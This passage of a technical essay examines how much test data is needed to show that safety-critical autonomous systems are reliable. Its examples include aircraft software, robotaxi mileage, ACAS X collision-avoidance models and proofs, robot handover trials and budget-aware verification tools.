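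Simulation can also save trials when failures are rare. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that plain random simulation becomes inefficient as a robot improves, because nearly every run succeeds. In importance sampling, the engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. For example, if wet patches appear 100 times as often as in reality, each failure on one counts as a hundredth of a failure. Favouring the wrong conditions can make the estimate worse than plain sampling would.

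Scher and colleagues' method works even on systems whose inner workings are hidden, but it requires known probability distributions for the disturbances and sensor noise. Applying the correction for wet patches requires knowing how common they actually are. The method reduces the number of simulated runs, but someone must still measure the site's conditions.

### The case against testing alone

The amount of data needed to show that failures are rare became a serious problem when computers took over safety-critical functions in aircraft. A common requirement for civil transport planes was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of one such failure over 30 years, and a plane has many critical systems.

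In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Such a system averages 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so the test would take 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They note that these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

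Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from how fast its failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. They fitted a trend to published data on each of six programs and extended it to the required reliability level. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The estimates for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

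Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Large faults show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and each matter less.

Experiments with separately written programs found that redundancy helps less than it would if the programs failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 uses, and did so independently, both would fail together once in a million. An engineer could then test each one about 3,000 times instead of testing the pair 3 million times. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates, because that also means waiting for extremely rare events.

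Their argument has an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same level takes only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they are not usually considered real-time systems, the subject of the paper. A digital flight control system processes about ten inputs per second or more, and engineers can do little to reduce that rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others. The exception seldom helps much with facts about the surroundings, because testers cannot speed up a winter as they can a program's inputs.

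### From 275 million miles to the robotaxi fleets

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing at 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

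This is the most favourable case. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release.

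| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers, with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. From Kalra and Paddock's graph, he read that about a million miles would then be enough, which is 100 cars driving for one year. This reduces the driving needed by more than 99% if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier on average than a human driver's, an assumption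 that needs separate evidence.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven about that many miles without a human driver. Its total was 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company added about 50 million of those miles in the last three months and that its fleet now exceeds 4,000 cars. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

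Driving the required distance does not meet the benchmark, because the miles included at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts this death even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have a one-in-five chance of at most one death. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

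The data are already informative for less severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). With 64 events, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the crash rate to within about 25%. The rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026), and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Waymo's own comparison, covering all its miles, shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

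These figures apply to certain streets in certain cities. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and cannot match the time of day, and its cities have almost no snow, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three drove into an active construction zone, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Driving on city streets would not have measured how the cars handle a freeway work zone, however much of it Waymo had done.

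Kalra and Paddock were right that driving could not prove safety before release, since Waymo collected most of its miles while running a taxi service. They were too pessimistic about how fast a fleet would grow, though even at Waymo's mid-2026 pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. Smaller fleets still have about as little evidence as Google had in 2016. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* reports nine months of driving in Singapore without an injury. Under the zero-failure rule, that distance rules out only injury rates above roughly 33 times the average for human drivers in America.

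### What prior evidence can save

The zero-failure rule ignores anything known about the system before the test. Engineers usually know something from the design, similar products or a proof, and Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with test results. Littlewood and Strigini use a model in which, without any prior belief, t hours of failure-free running give a 50% chance of another t hours without failure. In a simple version of their model, prior belief counts as extra test hours, so an observer who initially expects a median of b hours to the first failure will expect a median of b + t further hours after t hours without failure. To reach a median of a million hours with a thousand hours of testing, the observer must already expect a median of 999,000 hours before the test.

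It is hard to defend one exact prior distribution, and a convenient choice can hide a lot of optimism. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the assessor commit to only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% sure that the system has no fault that could cause this failure". The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with them. In this example, it assumes that if the system does have a fault, its failure probability lies only just above the accepted limit ε, where testing has the most trouble finding it. With θ for the prior probability of no fault, the confidence after n trials without failure is

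θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ)

| Prior probability of no fault | Trials for a limit of 1 in 100 | Running time for a limit of 1 in 10⁹ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 512 | 587,000 years |
| 50% | 293 | 336,000 years |
| 90% | 75 | 85,000 years |
| 94% | 20 | 22,000 years |

The table gives the testing needed for 95% confidence. Good prior evidence is useful for a modest requirement, where starting at 90% confidence cuts the number of trials from 299 to 75. It reduces testing for the aviation requirement by the same proportion, but 85,000 years of testing remain. Even an assessor who starts at 94% needs 22,000 years of testing to gain the last percentage point.

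No assessor would claim that a robotaxi can never be involved in a death, so the assessor's prior claim has to be weaker. The ordinary rule requires 275 million death-free miles for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, the distance falls to 76 million miles. If the assessor is only 50% sure of this, the distance is 300 million miles, slightly more than under the ordinary rule. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, the conservative estimate of confidence stays at 90% after any number of death-free miles. This is because the true rate might be just below or just above the human rate, and a death-free record is about equally likely either way.

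The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. One source is a development method that has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. Each of those eight products must actually have met the requirement, but if the requirement was 10⁻⁹ per hour, nobody could have confirmed that by testing either. The new product must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini add that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

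A proof can also justify a strong belief that the robot's controller will brake in time if b is at least 4 m/s², which reduces the testing the controller needs. But the proof assumes this bound on b, so it is not evidence about the floor. The engineer's best prior evidence about the floor would be braking records from other warehouses with the same concrete and tyres.

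## What collecting the data has cost in practice

Braking records from other warehouses can help only if somebody has collected them and is willing to share. Since the 1980s, aviation has collected and shared data on one question, how aircraft move in the last minute before they nearly collide. Engineers need this data to evaluate collision-avoidance systems, which tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

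### Nine months of radar records

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor, ACAS X. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Flight tests can cover only a few situations, and recorded near mid-air collisions are too rare to fill the gap, as Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*. Safety analysts therefore use an encounter model, a statistical description of how two aircraft approach each other. They generate millions of artificial encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the collision-avoidance system.

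The research organization MITRE developed the first American encounter model in 1984, using 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites. It covered only vertical movement. In 2006 the FAA, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, for new models. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one of them, which was built from about 24 million flight hours of data collected by more than 120 radars between December 2007 and August 2008.

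The data collection required no new radars, because an air force squadron in Utah already received live feeds from FAA and military radars throughout the country. The published account gives the effort in sensors, months and flight hours, not in dollars. Even a dollar figure would be a poor guide to what a developer without such a network would have to pay.

Much of the work came after the recording. Software first picked out 5,156,995 candidate encounters, and a stricter filter for closeness and track quality left 943,386. The team set aside encounters in which both aircraft were flying under visual flight rules, since these belong in a separate model. They also removed formation flights, parallel landings and encounters in special-use airspace. This left 411,867 encounters, or 8% of the candidates.

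The tracks needed repair. Radar records each aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, but the model needs one every second, and transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet. The team deleted impossible jumps, such as ground speeds above 800 knots, then smoothed the tracks and filled in the missing seconds. They chose the amount of smoothing by inspecting the results of several settings on sample tracks, which requires people who know what a real flight path looks like.

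Even this much data was not enough to estimate the probability of every possible change from one second to the next, because a table of those probabilities would have had hundreds of millions of entries. Lincoln Laboratory instead used dynamic Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between variables, such as the effect of altitude on climb rate. This reduced the number of probabilities to thousands. As in the warehouse braking tests, assuming a structure reduced the amount of data needed. The team chose the dependencies by having an algorithm score candidate networks against the radar records, whereas the builders of earlier encounter models had relied largely on engineering judgement.

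The resulting model covers encounters between two aircraft with transponders, at least one of them in contact with air traffic control. A companion model, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008), covers aircraft that may be out of contact. Neither model covers most balloons, gliders and ultralights. Radar gives only the horizontal position of an aircraft without a transponder, so its climb rate is unknown. The records also contain few unmanned aircraft, if any, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying the model to unmanned aircraft without adjustments.

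Engineers could reuse the method in Europe but not the numbers, so a European version of the model required its own radar data, more than 12 million flight hours from six air traffic service providers.

Once the American model existed, reusing it was quick. Within seven months, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar had used it to assess a new version of TCAS in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009). All three had helped to build the model, so outsiders might have needed longer.

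### What the proofs about ACAS X assume

ACAS X chooses its advice by looking up scores in a large precomputed table. One part of the table in the 2015 version had more than 38 million points, too many to verify one at a time. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead used KeYmaera, the theorem prover from the ground-robot study, to establish the positions and speeds from which following a given piece of advice always prevents a near mid-air collision. They then compared these safe regions with the advice in the table and reported the mismatches to the developers.

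The proof takes several facts about sensors and people as given.

| Subject | Assumption | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | They give the exact position and speed of both aircraft | A simplification |
| The pilot receiving advice | Responds within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity | The ACAS X design figures |
| The same pilot, when the advice becomes more urgent | Responds within 3 seconds, with at least a third of gravity | The ACAS X design figures |
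| The pilot's own horizontal path | Straight, at constant speed | Most planes fly straight most of the time |
| The other aircraft, or intruder | Flies in a straight line at constant speed and never changes its rate of climb | The same |

The pilot's reaction time affects the result about as directly as the robot's does in the warehouse. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, closing at 600 knots, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and another 2.4 seconds to finish its first 100 feet. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the total is about 10.6 seconds. The advice therefore has to come when the aircraft are at least 11,200 feet apart for one to climb 100 feet before the horizontal gap shrinks to 500 feet. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond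 to advice given at that distance, the aircraft will have climbed only 26 feet by then.

Reaction time and acceleration are symbols in the proof, like the robot's b, but the assumption that the intruder flies straight is part of the equations of motion, so relaxing it takes a new proof. The assumption also fits poorly with the radar records. Planes may well fly straight most of the time, but Kochenderfer and colleagues found that they often changed their motion several times during an encounter, both horizontally and vertically. That finding was published seven years before the proof.

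Someone had already paid for the information about intruders, but the proof could not yet use it. In a longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) say that restricting the aircraft's paths made the modelling and verification possible but weakens the overall safety guarantees.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes part of the restriction. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions, and proves that the pilot who receives the advice always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The intruder may change its rate of climb at any time in some of the models, and its horizontal direction to a limited extent in another. In exchange, the proof needs a new number, c, the greatest vertical acceleration the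 intruder can achieve. It also requires c to be small enough that the other aircraft can outmanoeuvre the intruder, since no strategy is certain to work against a more agile one.

This assumption is a better one to have to check, because every aircraft has some physical limit, whereas the assumption that the intruder never manoeuvres is often false. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it reasonable to obtain c from the intruder's aircraft type. This makes c easy to obtain for a common airliner, but somebody has to identify the type during the encounter and have a figure for it.

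The smoothed radar records cannot supply c, because smoothing removes the extremes that a worst-case bound depends on. The team prepared the data to describe typical motion, averaging each altitude with its neighbours using a bell-shaped weighting with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. An aircraft that goes from level flight to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute at a quarter of gravity does so in about three seconds, and after the smoothing its peak acceleration appears roughly twelve times too small. An engineer who wants c would have to go back to the raw tracks. If none of the 411,867 intruders had exceeded a certain acceleration, the zero-failure rule would put the share that do at less than about one in 137,000. Lincoln Laboratory released the probability tables electronically, but not the complete track database, because of its size.

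### Cheaper data from shared receivers

Many aircraft broadcast their position, usually obtained from satellite navigation, through a system called ADS-B, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signals. The OpenSky Network, a non-profit, collects them from contributors around the world. According to *Classi-Fly* (2019), the network had more than 2,500 registered sensors by January 2020 and had stored over 16 trillion messages. It was adding 20 billion a day from more than 50,000 aircraft, and universities could use the data for free.

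Lincoln Laboratory has since built encounter models from these broadcasts. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) reports that the lowest layer of the 2008 model begins 1,000 feet above the ground, while the OpenSky models go down to 50 feet. The lower limit matters for small drones, which fly at heights the earlier data did not cover. The new models also treat helicopters, single-engine planes and multi-engine planes separately.

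Building the models still had a cost, even though the data were free. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) describes the software that Lincoln Laboratory had to develop to organize, archive and process the tracks, and the laboratory ran it on a supercomputer. Some labelling has become easier. *Classi-Fly* uses machine learning to infer an aircraft's category from open data, which could also help with the type-dependent limit c.

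Switching from radar to ADS-B receivers changed which aircraft are missing from the data. Military and civil radar can detect aircraft that send no signal, although it cannot measure their height. A network of ADS-B receivers does not record such aircraft, and its coverage depends on where contributors have put their receivers. Cheaper collection has filled the gap near the ground but still misses gliders and balloons that do not broadcast.

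Developers can now get the models from a public code repository, Airspace Encounter Models, which its maintainers intend to replace the laboratory's older website. A small drone company can therefore test its software against encounters it could never have recorded itself.

### A hundred handovers with ten volunteers

No existing network records how people take objects from robots, so researchers have to arrange the recording themselves. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that passes parts to someone assembling a table. The robot is supposed to let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory.

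The researchers began with a formal model and a probabilistic model checker. They had no measurements or hardware specifications for the sensors, so they assumed that each one was right 95% of the time. The model checker calculated a success rate of almost 100%. In a separate simulator, only 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, because the robot often dropped the object, which the formal model did not allow for. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. The robot dropped it only three times, so the simulator had been wrong too.

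Ten adults then took part in ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the object three times. This was enough to show that BERT 2 did not meet the factory requirement, because a robot with a true success rate of 95% would do this badly in fewer than 1% of such 100-handover tests.

The robot's time was probably the smallest part of the effort. The test had only 100 handovers, and the volunteers needed 48 practice runs beforehand because each had to succeed three times in a row. If the timings in the formal model are right, one handover takes about 26 seconds, so all 148 took little more than an hour of robot movement. The researchers also needed approval from a university ethics committee, signed consent from each volunteer and a motion-tracking system, and they had to review the video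 and sensor logs to find the cause of each failed handover. They report the number of trials but not how much the work cost.

The result applies to a narrow group. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked with robots before, none had a disability that would affect the task, and all were told to try to make the handover succeed. Webster and colleagues limit their claim to this "typical use case".

These limits leave out the more dangerous error. One requirement says that the robot must not release the object if the person is not ready. In all 100 trials the person was ready, so the trials contained no opportunity for a sensor to report readiness wrongly. The researchers then set the rate of such errors in the formal model to zero, and the model checker reported that the robot met the requirement with a probability of 1. That is close to a vacuous proof, because the model assumes a cooperative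 person and sensors that never make this mistake. Measuring the real rate would mean asking volunteers to look away or loosen their grip while a robot holds something over their feet. (A soft object would make this safer, but might also change how people pull.)

Measuring the sensor reliabilities did not immediately correct the formal model either. When the researchers replaced the guessed values with the measured ones, the predicted success rate stayed at almost 100%.

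| Version of the formal model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor reliability of 95% | Almost 100% |
| Measured failure rates, applied to every sensor reading | Almost 100% |
| Measured failure rates, applied once per handover | 90.0% |
| The same, with dropped objects | 88.2% |
| The same, with a rare software crash | 88.0% |

In the model, each sensor could try again until the robot ran out of time, and each reading was independent of the last. But the pull sensor's measured failure rate of 7% was per handover, not per reading. It failed when people pulled too gently, and someone who pulls gently is likely to still be doing so a fraction of a second later. Cubing a camera's miss rate to get the chance of missing three frames in a row is the same mistake if glare spoils every frame. The engineer has to know what unit a measured rate applies to, and a data sheet may not include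 that information.

### What a simulator needs before it can replace trials

Simulation is the obvious way to avoid such costs. Besides the pilotless aircraft whose probabilities came from small simulations, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* lists a model of a robot swarm whose builders estimated the probabilities of moving between states and then checked them in a simulator. Such a check can catch errors in the estimates, but not those caused by a wrong assumption about the real robots that is also built into the simulator.

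The 20% drop rate in the BERT 2 simulator came partly from default values that nobody had replaced. Webster and colleagues put in more realistic figures for the object's weight and material and for the limits of the robot's joints. They also made the simulated motion tracker lose the object in 3.1% of cases, as the real one had. They could not work out from the recordings how hard people pull, so they lowered the simulator's minimum pulling force from 5 to 1 newton by trial and error until the failure rate looked right.

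After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers succeeded, or 87.8%. Webster and colleagues average this with the 88.0% from the formal model and the 88.0% from the trials, and report 87.9% ± 0.1%. That margin is far too narrow for the robot's true success rate. The simulation and the formal model agree with the trials because the researchers adjusted both to match them. The trials included only 100 handovers, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 80% and 94%. Narrowing this to one percentage point either way would take about 4,000 handovers with volunteers, and simulated handovers cannot replace them.

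Comparing only the overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. The tuned simulator lost track of the object too often (4.2% instead of 3.1%) and missed the person's pull too rarely (6.5% instead of 7.1%). Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. Before relying on the simulator in a new situation, such as one with a heavier object, an engineer needs to check each type of failure separately, because the new situation will not change them all equally.

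It also helps to check whether the simulator produces the situations that matter. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so the 500 runs never tested the speed limit that applies at that distance. In the real trials, people came that close at least 90 times.

In one of the 500 simulated runs, the robot's control software crashed because it could not reach the program that plans its movements, a fault that had not appeared in the trials with volunteers. A series of 100 real trials would miss a fault this rare about four times out of five. Nobody knows whether it also occurs on the real robot, since the simulation may have overloaded the computer, but the researchers added it to the formal model as a precaution. Simulation was well suited to finding this fault because it ran the robot's actual control code, but it had no comparable basis for reproducing how people pull.

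### What makes the data expensive

The least expensive data in these cases were by-products of other activities. Air traffic controllers need radar whether or not anyone studies near-collisions, aircraft broadcast their positions to each other, and Waymo collects most of its miles through its taxi service. When no existing activity records the data, as with the handovers, the engineer has to pay for every observation.

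| Effort | What it recorded | Where much of the effort went | What stayed uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model | 24 million flight hours, 411,867 encounters | Cleaning the tracks and building the model | Nearly all unmanned aircraft; gliders and balloons |
| OpenSky and the models built from it | Over 16 trillion messages by January 2020 | Sorting and processing | Aircraft that do not broadcast |
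| BERT 2 trials | 100 handovers, plus 48 practice runs and 100 grip tests | Approval, volunteers, tracking equipment, review of failures | People who are untrained, careless or not ready |

Even 24 million hours of flying contain too few near mid-air collisions for a direct analysis, so Lincoln Laboratory had to construct a model and could not simply replay recordings. For BERT 2, the frequent failures were easy to find, but working with people was difficult. Safety and ethics limit how often a researcher can repeat such a trial, especially one in which something is supposed to go wrong.

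In SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving, researchers put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. The recordings show what drivers do before a crash, but every car needs its own equipment. For the German highD dataset, researchers filmed motorways from drones. One drone records every vehicle in view without equipping any of them, but only on a short stretch of road and in suitable weather. With either method, developers must still decide which behaviour a proof should allow for. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model must include about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. Developers choose the values themselves and still need data to defend them.

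Recent work has made parts of the proofs easier to reuse, but not the measurements. The first ACAS X model has two descriptions of the safe region, one convenient for the proof and the other for comparison with the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety proof over from one description to the other without starting again, but the proof still assumes that the pilot responds in time.

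How much others can reuse a measurement depends largely on whether it describes the surroundings or one particular machine. Every maker of collision-avoidance systems has to account for the same movements of other aircraft, so it made sense for government agencies to pay for the data once and let everybody use the model. How often BERT 2 drops objects is little use to anyone with a different robot hand. The force with which people pull on an object would have been useful to every developer of a robot that hands things over, but it was the one quantity Webster and colleagues could not recover from their recordings.

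## Spending a limited data budget where it settles the verdict

When observations are scarce, a verification tool that accounts for uncertainty may return an inconclusive verdict, meaning that the information supplied is too imprecise to confirm or refute the requirement. Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, give the example of a web server that has to handle at least 92% of requests successfully, at 99% confidence. With few observations, the 99% confidence interval for its success probability might run from 76% to 98%, so the server could be far below the requirement or comfortably above it.

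A tool given only a single best estimate, the middle of the interval at 0.87, would report a violation even though the data do not rule out 0.95. Alasmari and colleagues point out that the risk of relying on such an estimate is treated as unacceptable in medicine and civil engineering but rarely considered in research on software performance and dependability.

More data will narrow the interval, but most systems have several unknown quantities, and the engineer has to choose which to measure. Some hardly affect the verdict, and a trial of one quantity may cost a hundred times as much as a trial of another.

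### How VERACITY chooses the next test

Alasmari and colleagues built a tool called VERACITY to make this choice. It works on a Markov chain, a model that lists the states a system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. Engineers estimate the unknown probabilities by testing the system's components separately.

Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, use a small chain of this kind for a fruit-picking robot. The robot gets into position with probability 0.9. It then fails to pick the fruit with probability x. After a failed pick it starts again with probability y, and otherwise gives up. If S is the probability that it gets the fruit in the end, then

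S = 0.9 × ((1 − x) + x·y·S)

because a robot that starts again has the same chance as before. Solving for S gives

S = 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

A parametric model checker derives such formulas automatically, even for chains too large to solve by hand. The formula also shows how sensitive the result is to each unknown. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.787, S is 0.80. Raising x by 0.01 lowers S by about 0.0042, while raising y by 0.01 increases it by about 0.0027, so an error in x changes S about one and a half times as much as an equal error in y.

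VERACITY proceeds in rounds, each with its own share of the budget:

1. The tool computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability from the observations so far. Using the formulas, it turns these into an interval for each requirement.
2. If every interval lies on the right side of its limit, the system passes. If any interval lies wholly on the wrong side, the system fails. Otherwise the tool works out how many tests of each component to buy next or, if no money is left, reports that the budget is exhausted.
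3. An engineer or a script runs those tests.
4. The tool adds the results to the earlier observations and starts the next round.

When choosing tests, the tool ignores requirements it has already confirmed. If one of the others looks likely to fail, the tool concentrates on it, because a single violation ends the work. To judge this, the tool divides how far the interval must shrink for a failure by how far it must shrink for a pass, and treats failure as likely if the ratio is below a threshold, 0.15 by default. The web server fails once the upper end of its interval drops from 0.98 to below 0.92, a distance of 0.06, and passes once the lower end rises from 0.76 to 0.92, a distance of 0.16. The ratio is 0.375, so the tool does not treat the server as a likely failure.

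If no requirement qualifies, the tool uses all the open ones. It gives each a weight, which is larger when the requirement's interval is wide and its limit lies near the middle of that interval. For each component, the tool multiplies the weights by the sensitivities and adds the results. It splits the money among the components in proportion to these totals, then divides each share by the price of one test to get the number of tests.

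No method can guarantee reaching a verdict with the least data. Suppose two services, A and B, must both respond in at least 90% of cases. If one of them never responds, testing only that service reveals the failure fastest, but nobody knows beforehand which one it is.

### What the savings looked like

The main case study is a tele-assistance system that uses outside services to analyse a patient's vital signs, change the medication or raise an alarm. One of its three requirements is that fewer than 4% of requests end in a service failure. The reliability of the three services is unknown, and testing the alarm service costs twice as much as testing either of the others. In one run at 95% confidence, VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units. Confirming them by dividing the money equally among the services cost 125,000 units.

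Alasmari and colleagues then generated 33 random scenarios for this system and 30 for an online shop, with tests costing between 1 and 5 units. The table gives the median extra cost of dividing the money equally instead of using VERACITY.

| Confidence level | Tele-assistance | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% |
| 95% | 42% | 26% |
| 99% | 335% | 38% |

VERACITY cost less in 25 to 32 of the 33 tele-assistance scenarios, depending on the confidence level, and in 21 to 23 of the 30 shop scenarios. Where it cost more, the difference was usually small or the total cost of verification was low.

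These savings come from simulated tests, in which a random number generator supplied every outcome and the researchers drew the true probabilities and the limits at random between 0 and 1. A robot maker is more likely to compare a success rate of 0.97 with a requirement of 0.95, and the savings could be quite different in that case.

The procedure also checks its intervals after every round and stops at the first conclusive result, so the risks of a misleading sample add up over the rounds, just as they do over several facts. With ten planned rounds, an engineer would need 99.5% intervals in each to keep 95% confidence overall. Alasmari and colleagues' intervals are already somewhat wide, which partly offsets this risk.

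### Splitting £40,000 between two conditions

A small example shows how to divide a test budget well. A delivery robot completes its mission if it crosses a wet loading bay without getting stuck and then reads the label on the right shelf. Each crossing trial costs £400 because it requires closing and wetting the bay, while each label trial costs £4. The engineer expects success rates of 0.95 for the crossing and 0.90 for the label. If the two are independent, the mission succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The required probability is 0.80, and the budget is £40,000.

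An error in the crossing rate affects the mission rate 0.90 times as much, and an error in the label rate affects it 0.95 times as much. These are the sensitivities. A single yes-or-no trial with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.218 for the crossing and 0.300 for the label. After n₁ crossings and n₂ labels, the variance of the estimated mission rate is approximately

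(0.90 × 0.218)²/n₁ + (0.95 × 0.300)²/n₂

Running 99 trials of each uses up the budget and gives a standard deviation of 0.0348. The lower end of the 95% interval is then 0.855 − 1.96 × 0.0348 = 0.787, so the verdict is inconclusive.

To find a better split, write a for a condition's sensitivity times its standard deviation, and c for the price of a trial. The condition contributes a²/n to the variance, and one more trial reduces this by about a²/n². One more pound therefore reduces it by a²/(cn²). If a pound did more good on one condition than on the other, the engineer could improve the result by moving money. At the best split, a²/(cn²) is therefore the same for both conditions, which means that

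n ∝ sensitivity × standard deviation / √cost

This gives 0.196/20 = 0.0098 for the crossing and 0.285/2 = 0.1425 for the label, or about 14.5 label trials per crossing. The budget covers 87 crossings and 1,300 labels, and the lower limit rises to 0.811, which is a pass.

| Way of splitting £40,000 | Crossings | Labels | Lower limit | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of trials | 99 | 99 | 0.787 | 35% |
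| Equal money | 50 | 5,000 | 0.800 | 50% |
| VERACITY's rule | 48 | 5,135 | 0.799 | 49% |
| Square-root rule | 87 | 1,300 | 0.811 | 69% |

The lower limits assume that the trials come out exactly as expected. The last column allows for random variation in the results, given true rates of 0.95 and 0.90. Even with the best split, there is almost a one-in-three chance that the engineer spends £40,000 testing an adequate robot and still has no verdict.

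VERACITY's rule does no better here than splitting the money equally, because with a single requirement it divides the money by sensitivity alone, and the two sensitivities are almost the same. It does not account for how many trials each condition has already had, a factor that Alasmari and colleagues planned to add.

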